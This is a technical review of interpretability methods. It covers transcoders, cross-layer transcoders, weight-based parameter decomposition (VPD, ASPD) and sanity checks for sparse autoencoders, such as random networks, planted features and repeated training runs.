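Someone who studied this transcoder would conclude that the model treats $(1, 1)$ as a special case, but the MLP has no unit for it.

Olah got this result by training transcoders on a slightly larger problem. The original network takes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two neurons per coordinate to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$. When the coordinates varied independently, the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned a latent that fired on this repeated input and output the same vector. Its latents for the three coordinates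 also rotated so that they no longer fired on the repeated input, like A and B in the example.

Olah calls such a latent a "datapoint feature". It forms only if the data repeats an input and the loss rewards sparsity, and its strength depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strongly the loss rewards sparsity. A datapoint feature can be correct if the model has memorised the input, as language models do with some passages. Training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so real transcoders could easily learn false datapoint features too. But Olah doesn't test this in a language model, and describes the results as very preliminary.

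### Matching the Jacobian

The two networks in the example agree at $(1, 1)$, but their derivatives there are different:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Changing $x_1$ changes only $y_1$ in the MLP, but it changes both outputs in the transcoder. Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty to the training loss,

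$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the entries. In the example it is 2. Jacobian SAEs push derivatives towards zero, whereas this penalty pushes them towards the MLP's own values.

Calculating both Jacobians in full would take far too much compute for a large model. Olah instead multiplies their difference by a random vector and squares the length of the result, which gives the right penalty on average, up to a constant. This takes little compute because backpropagation can find the product without calculating either Jacobian in full.

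In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the latents for the three repeated coordinates stayed slightly rotated. But a transcoder can partly correct the derivatives with latents that don't describe anything the MLP does. For example, the latent $\text{ReLU}(50x - 49.99)$ has an activation of only 0.01 at $x = 1$, so it adds almost nothing to an L1 penalty, but its slope there is 50. A sparsity penalty closer to a count of active latents discourages such latents more than L1 does.

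Olah also doubts that a transcoder's Jacobian should match the MLP's perfectly. If an MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help with other features, its Jacobian may have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. The small ones are side effects of superposition, and a good transcoder should leave them out. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many public transcoder latents didn't match the MLP's Jacobian, but some of that mismatch could have been harmless.

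### Colour and shape in a transcoder

A transcoder can learn the wrong units even if no input is especially common. Suppose an MLP responds to colour and shape separately and adds the two responses. For a red square, it outputs a "red" vector plus a "square" vector, which are perpendicular and each have length 1.

A transcoder could have a composed latent with activation

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1),$$

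where each term is 1 if the property is present and 0 otherwise. This latent has an activation of 1 for a red square and 0 for a blue square, a red circle or a blue circle. Four such latents reproduce the MLP's output for all four objects, with one active at a time. The penalty is $1.41\phi$, compared with $2\phi$ for separate latents. Training would therefore favour the composed latents, as it does in an SAE, although this MLP never combines colour with shape. This follows from the form of the loss and isn't an experimental result.

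Training on the MLP's output can't distinguish the two sets of latents, because both reproduce that output exactly on the training data. If that data had no green objects, the MLP would still respond to a green square, but every composed latent would be zero and the transcoder would output nothing. Matching Jacobians should help, because making a square slightly less red changes only the colour response in the MLP but weakens both the colour and shape responses in the transcoder.

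### Skipping a middle layer

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also differ from the model's mechanism by producing a late MLP's output from latents it computed much earlier. Lange and colleagues, in *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, argue that CLTs therefore tend to skip steps the model performs in its middle layers. Their work began as a forum post, and ICML 2026 lists a paper version.

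They built a small model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is $+1$ or $-1$, and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons, $\text{ReLU}(a-b-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a-1)$, $\text{ReLU}(c-d-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$. One of the first two outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of the last two outputs 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second MLP has a single neuron, which adds up these four values, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

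A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both MLPs perfectly. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, none of its second-layer latents were ever active. Instead, four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the second MLP's output directly. The CLT therefore replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced both MLPs perfectly, but their second layer used the first MLP's output, as the model's second MLP does.

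If a researcher stops the second MLP from reading the first MLP's output, the real model can no longer find the answer, even though the CLT's circuit implies that this should make no difference.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Suppose a CLT writes a vector of length 1 at each of nine layers. With nine separate latents, the L1 penalty is $9\phi$. With a single latent, the nine decoder vectors have a total length of $\sqrt 9 = 3$, so the penalty is $3\phi$. Under the tanh penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use, the single latent may add only about as much penalty as one ordinary latent, as in the Copenhagen example. The penalty depends only on the number and strength of the latents, so merging genuine steps reduces it as much as merging repeats does.

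However, a lookup table works well here because there are only 16 inputs. Language models have far more, so a CLT might not have enough latents to skip many steps. One commenter on the post wanted to see the toy CLT give wrong outputs on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$, since they cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions. Lange replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently, as when one multiplies by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school.

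### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps in language models?

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of shortcuts in GPT-2 small by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10,000 latents per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also measured how much each layer's latents contributed to Gemma 2 2B's top prediction on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers with a public CLT, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with public per-layer transcoders.

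A faithful CLT could produce the same pattern. If a feature appears early and later MLPs only repeat it, the CLT should represent it with one early latent, and that latent should receive all the attribution. The post acknowledges that such a feature can look identical to a shortcut.

Its main case study is how Gemma 2 2B, which has memorised the MIT software licence, predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had some latents that promote words about selling and others that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb latents weren't specific to the licence, since they fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

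The researchers couldn't find a matching latent in the CLT. In its graph, the "sell" latents were connected mostly to latents in the first two layers, as if the model had simply memorised the passage. With the per-layer transcoders, the model seemed to combine general grammar with a small memorised correction.

The steering results are good evidence that Gemma has a direction for the form of a verb, and that the CLT missed it. But this is a single example, and a commenter pointed out that the CLT might just have missed one feature. The researchers also accept that the CLT could be right about memorisation and the per-layer transcoders wrong. In the comments, Lange adds that CLTs do badly on memorised text, which is puzzling because that text should be the easiest for them if they are good at learning lookup tables.

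CLTs don't skip every middle step, since the graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku included latents for Texas. The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to Austin, which could reflect a shortcut in Haiku itself or one introduced by the CLT.

The researchers suggest several changes to CLT training, none of which they had systematically tested. They consider it most promising to measure the length of each of a latent's decoder vectors separately and add the lengths up, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers is $9\phi$ instead of $3\phi$. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would also reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to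 about 400.

### Decomposing the weights instead

All these problems arise because a transcoder is a new network that imitates the MLP. Researchers could instead split the model's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights. They could then remove a part from the model itself, whereas removing a transcoder latent doesn't correspond to any particular change in the MLP's weights.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of this approach, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The method treats all the network's weights as one vector and splits that vector into components. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should matter on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. On each input, the method uses attributions to choose which components to keep.

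This took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made it more practical, but tested it only on toy models. The newer method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces and trains a second network to predict which pieces matter on each input. It then checks those predictions by randomly removing some of the other pieces. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to transformers, including a layer of GPT-2 small.

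In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta .$$

Each piece reads the input along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder that makes the sum exact. For every token, the second network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on.

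The model's output should stay the same for every allowed choice of these numbers. Nobody can check every choice, so VPD draws some at random and uses an optimiser to search for others that change the output as much as possible. The loss adds the resulting KL divergences to penalties on the number of important pieces and the size of the remainder. It also penalises pieces that are important too often, since such a piece may combine two unrelated functions.

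The two-number example shows how this prevents memorisation. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which copies both numbers. One piece copies $x_1$, another copies $x_2$, and a special piece maps the common input $(1, 1)$ to itself. If only the special piece is on, the output for $(1, 1)$ is correct, so a method that always removed all the unimportant pieces together would not penalise the special piece. But VPD also tests the case where the first piece stays on, which changes the output to $(2, 1)$, so the special piece causes a large loss.

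The same argument applies to colour and shape. A composed piece for red circles would also respond to the red in a red square. If VPD left this piece on for a red square, the piece would add an unwanted response to circles. A separate piece for circles would add nothing, so VPD should learn the separate pieces instead.

### What the weight methods have shown

VPD started with 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 important on each token. Starting with more pieces didn't increase the number used, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries used many more latents. This suggests that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

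VPD also works on attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. In the model's second layer, one piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to those tokens. In another test, the researchers edited a single piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

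When the decomposition keeps only the important pieces, it is much less exact, and the model performs about as well as it did after 8 to 12% of its original training. Another test was to search for combinations of unimportant pieces that damage the output. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the output was completely different.

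Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some weakness of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 500 unused pieces each add 0.01 to some value and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Together they cancel out, but removing all the negative ones raises the value by 5. A reasonable decomposition could therefore fail such a test, though nobody knows how much robustness is enough. In a separate summary, they say that searching for harmful combinations was important for finding which pieces a circuit needs. This casts some doubt on circuits found without such a search.

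The method also takes a lot of compute. Going by the settings in the paper, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training used about 13 billion tokens. Even a perfect list of pieces wouldn't fully explain the model, because the pieces interact through the MLP's nonlinear neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study those interactions.

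### Comparisons with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same four-layer model. When each method used its usual loss, VPD damaged the model's predictions less for a given number of active units. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders train on the output of each MLP. VPD's training also used about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders' training.

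When the team trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its advantage. The best transcoders with 16 active latents per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But those transcoders work well only on the kind of input they were trained on. VPD, in contrast, raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 with or without errors from earlier layers in its inputs, and when the team replaced only one MLP at a time.

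This stability fits the claim that VPD keeps more of the original mechanism. But VPD's training removes many different combinations of pieces, which could explain some of the stability. The comparison would be more convincing if transcoders had similar training, or if someone who hadn't developed VPD ran it.

VPD may also be hard to use on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* presents a different method, ASPD, and compares the two on single weight matrices from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. In an intruder test on Gemma, the pieces that VPD found scored 0.20, the same as guessing, while those from ASPD scored 0.62. The VPD pieces also fired on many of the same tokens as one another. However, ASPD's developers made this comparison, and VPD's developers had tuned VPD for much smaller models.

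ASPD scales better because it trains each piece on the output of its own weight matrix and uses an SAE-like encoder to decide when the piece is active. But it drops VPD's requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. The ASPD paper found that these requirements had mixed or negative effects. Without them, nothing in ASPD directly prevents the special piece for $(1, 1)$. The paper also shows that a transcoder is a special case of its framework, so splitting weights isn't enough to guarantee the right mechanism.

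### What interventions and error terms can catch

A transcoder with the wrong mechanism can still be useful if researchers check its predictions on the original model, as Ameisen and colleagues do for attribution graphs. For example, if the step from a city to its state existed only in the CLT, replacing Texas features with California features would probably not have made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

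The choice of intervention matters, though. Suppose a researcher in the colour-and-shape example subtracts the "red square" latent's output from the MLP's output. Both responses disappear, as the transcoder predicts, even though the MLP has no unit for red squares. A better test is to remove red from the MLP's input. The transcoder then predicts that both responses will disappear, but the real MLP keeps its response to the square.

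Error terms can also fail to reveal this problem. The transcoder with latents A, B and C has no error at $(1, 1)$, although it computes the output differently from the MLP. At $(0.5, 0.5)$, both of its outputs are too low by 0.5. Researchers should therefore remeasure the error after changing the input, instead of holding it fixed as an attribution graph does. If the error stays small across many such changes, the transcoder is much more likely to work the way the MLP does.

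## Control tests: random networks, planted features and repeated training

Interventions and error measurements test one dictionary at a time, while control tests check the method that produced it by applying it where researchers already know something about the right answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the method should not find signs of learned features there. It should find features that researchers have deliberately built into a network. If researchers train the same kind of dictionary twice on the same model, the two should contain mostly the same features.

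A good result is evidence that a method finds the model's features only if a method that found something else would probably do worse. Several standard scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't meet this condition.

### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

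| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and output matrices |
| Noise control | No weights, but each token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs |

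A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 latents from each SAE and then, in the fuzzing test, judged whether a latent fires on highlighted tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's. The gap in fuzzing scores was wider in the smallest model. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

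One latent from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised model shows how this can happen. It fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A person could describe this latent easily, although the model has learned nothing about the word. A given token always has the same embedding, and the random layers preserve enough of the differences between tokens for an SAE to detect them. In the noise control, tokens have no fixed embedding, so the scores collapse.

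One objection is that the SAE isn't making a mistake here, because random networks pass on real structure from their inputs. Suppose the embeddings are $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of sparse features and $D$ holds their directions. A random layer that multiplies by $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which contains the same sparse features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random MLP can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They don't know which effect matters more in transformers.

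I think this objection defends the SAE but not the score. The "Stark" latent is a real feature of the activations, but no later layer has learned to use it, so a high score can't show that a latent is part of a learned computation.

In Heap and colleagues' experiments, latents in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents also had clear descriptions. In the random models, latents mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that checking whether latents recur across seeds also helps distinguish trained from random models. Few latents recurred across SAEs trained with different seeds on a random GPT-2, even though their descriptions could still score highly.

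No one seems to have published this test for transcoders, end-to-end SAEs or the Local Interaction Basis (LIB). The closest test, on Jacobian SAEs, found sparser connections in a trained model than in a random one. A transcoder trained on a random MLP could probably still learn latents for single tokens, since the same token would give similar inputs and outputs each time. Comparing the connections between latents would therefore be more useful than comparing the latents' descriptions.

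### Planted features in artificial activations

The simplest way to plant features is to generate activations from known directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. They gave their SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct L0. They scored recovery by the cosine similarity between each planted direction and the closest latent. Random latents would score about 0.35.

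The comparison covered four kinds of SAE, including BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch instead of on each token, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the planted features varied in frequency, the rarest were active in about three of every million examples and the most common in about 6% of examples. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the share of features they recovered ranged from 7% to 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Real activations also have many rare features, so SAEs trained on them could have a similar problem.

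SAEs recover features much better in easier settings. Heap and colleagues ran a toy test with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at once. The SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly for a range of sparsity penalties.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* plants 80 directions freely in 32 dimensions and confines another 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. A typical latent for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although different runs found similar subspaces for them. An SAE can therefore find the right subspace without finding the right directions in it.

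No later layer uses the artificial activations, so these tests show only whether an SAE finds features of the activations.

### Planted features in networks

To test whether a method finds features of the model, researchers need a network whose computation they know. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, the transcoder matched the MLP's real neurons better than the SAE did. But transcoders learned a false unit for a repeated input in Olah's toy model, and a cross-layer transcoder skipped a step in the hand-built XOR model. LIB had mixed results on modular addition.

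Researchers can also train a network with so few connections that they can read its circuits from the weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which most weights are zero. For simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss, and removing a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which wasn't true of an ordinary Pythia model.

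These models would be a good test for transcoders, because a researcher could compare the transcoder's circuit with the one in the weights. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. The circuit in the weights would be an imperfect reference, since researchers still find it by pruning and interpret its nodes themselves. The test might also be too easy for SAEs, because training with sparse weights makes the residual stream sparser.

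### Training the same SAE again

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

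Two TopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

Some of the latents that didn't recur were still meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run fired on fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss latents that people would find useful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

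*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives a higher figure for 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, where a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because this one compared only decoder directions, let several latents match the same partner, and used smaller dictionaries on the residual stream.

About 52% of the GPT-2 latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. This second group still made up about 8% of the dictionary after training on 10 billion tokens. These latents fired less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned word fragments. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents.

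### Training the same transcoder again

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a similar test on TopK transcoders for one late MLP in Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as shared if some latent in a second run had a cosine similarity to it above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder. The last column gives the fraction of shared latents that also closely matched one of the MLP's neurons.

| Latents | Shared | Share of dictionary | Share of all activations | Shared latents that match a neuron |
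|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% | 78% |
| 131,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% | 67% |
| 262,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% | 48% |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about twice as many shared ones. The number of shared latents levels off close to the number of units in the MLP, which has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units if positive and negative activations count separately.

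How much transcoders reliably find besides neurons depends on the type of transcoder. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 latents shared about 67,000 across runs, and at most 13,000 of those could match a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study what the other shared latents represent. These latents could be features that the MLP spreads over several neurons, or patterns in the text that every run learns to use.

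We can't tell from these figures whether transcoders are more or less stable than SAEs, because the studies used different models and matching rules. Shabalin and Piotrowski report a similar pattern for SAEs on the MLP's output.

We know less about the effect of changing the training text. When Braun and colleagues compared seeds, the text differed between runs but came from the same collection of web pages. A harder test would be to train one dictionary on web pages and another on, say, computer code, then check whether the two dictionaries represent features that occur in both kinds of text the same way.

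### Why stability isn't enough

Two very different dictionaries can't both be the correct list of a model's features, unless the model uses a whole plane in which no direction is special. Different training runs could then find different latents that span the same plane. But a researcher who wants to interpret a single latent still needs it to recur across runs.

A method can also produce the same wrong result every time. PCA returns the same directions on every run, yet in the ten-neuron $x^2$ network it misses the one direction that affects the output. Many training runs could also produce the same composed "red square" latent even though the model processes colour and shape separately.

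The choice of loss affects stability too. At a similar L0 on GPT-2, 81% of latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty were stable, compared with 52% in TopK SAEs. But the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance (83% against 89%). They could be more stable because their training involves fewer arbitrary choices, or because the L1 penalty pushes every run towards the same compromise.

Finally, dictionaries can agree because they started from the same weights. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one random seed for every SAE in its first Gemma Scope collection. A study that found matching latents in that collection's SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore have overestimated how well independent SAEs would agree.

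Shabalin and Piotrowski show how strong this effect can be. When they initialized a transcoder's encoder vectors near the directions of MLP neurons, 92% of them ended with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder also reached the same loss faster than after a random start. Two runs initialized this way could therefore agree closely even if the training data had not determined their latents.

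### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Another control keeps the real model but restricts what the dictionary can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. One kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with its encoder directions. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or above.

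The table gives the explained variance of JumpReLU SAEs with an L0 of 160 and the RAVEL scores of BatchTopK SAEs. RAVEL tests whether one fact about a city can be changed without changing others.

| SAE | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

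The soft-frozen SAE also scored nearly as high as the fully trained one on automated interpretability (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the soft-frozen SAE isn't really random. A latent that starts along a random direction $r$, at right angles to a useful direction $t$, can move to $0.8r + 0.6t$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $t$. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this latent has learned a lot. The strictly frozen SAEs did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL, so those tests do detect some learning.

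Sparse probing is less informative. When researchers classified text using only the best single latent, a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With over 70,000 latents to choose from, some will separate almost any two kinds of text, whatever their decoder directions are.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison for transcoders, and Korznikov and colleagues say they didn't run it. Some evidence suggests that the random starting values matter for transcoders too. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that encoder vectors that didn't match a neuron had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting values, compared with close to zero for those that did. In a JumpReLU transcoder, though, most active latents moved far from their starting values whether or not they matched a neuron.

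### How each method did

The table combines these results with those from the earlier experiments. "Mixed" means the result depended on the measure, the setting or the version of the method. "Untested" means there is no well-known published test, although a lesser-known one may exist.

Several cells each depend on a single study. The pass for end-to-end SAEs with the downstream term comes from pairs of runs on GPT-2 small, and the pass for Jacobian SAEs covers only the sparsity of their connections. The cross-layer transcoder failed on one very small network. For LIB, the known answer came from earlier research on modular addition rather than from planted features.

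| Method | Random network | Planted or known features | Repeated training | Random dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local SAE | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| End-to-end SAE | Untested | Untested | Failed | Untested |
| End-to-end SAE with downstream term | Untested | Untested | Passed | Untested |
| Jacobian SAE | Passed | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Per-layer transcoder | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Untested |
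| Cross-layer transcoder | Untested | Failed | Untested | Untested |
| LIB | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Untested |
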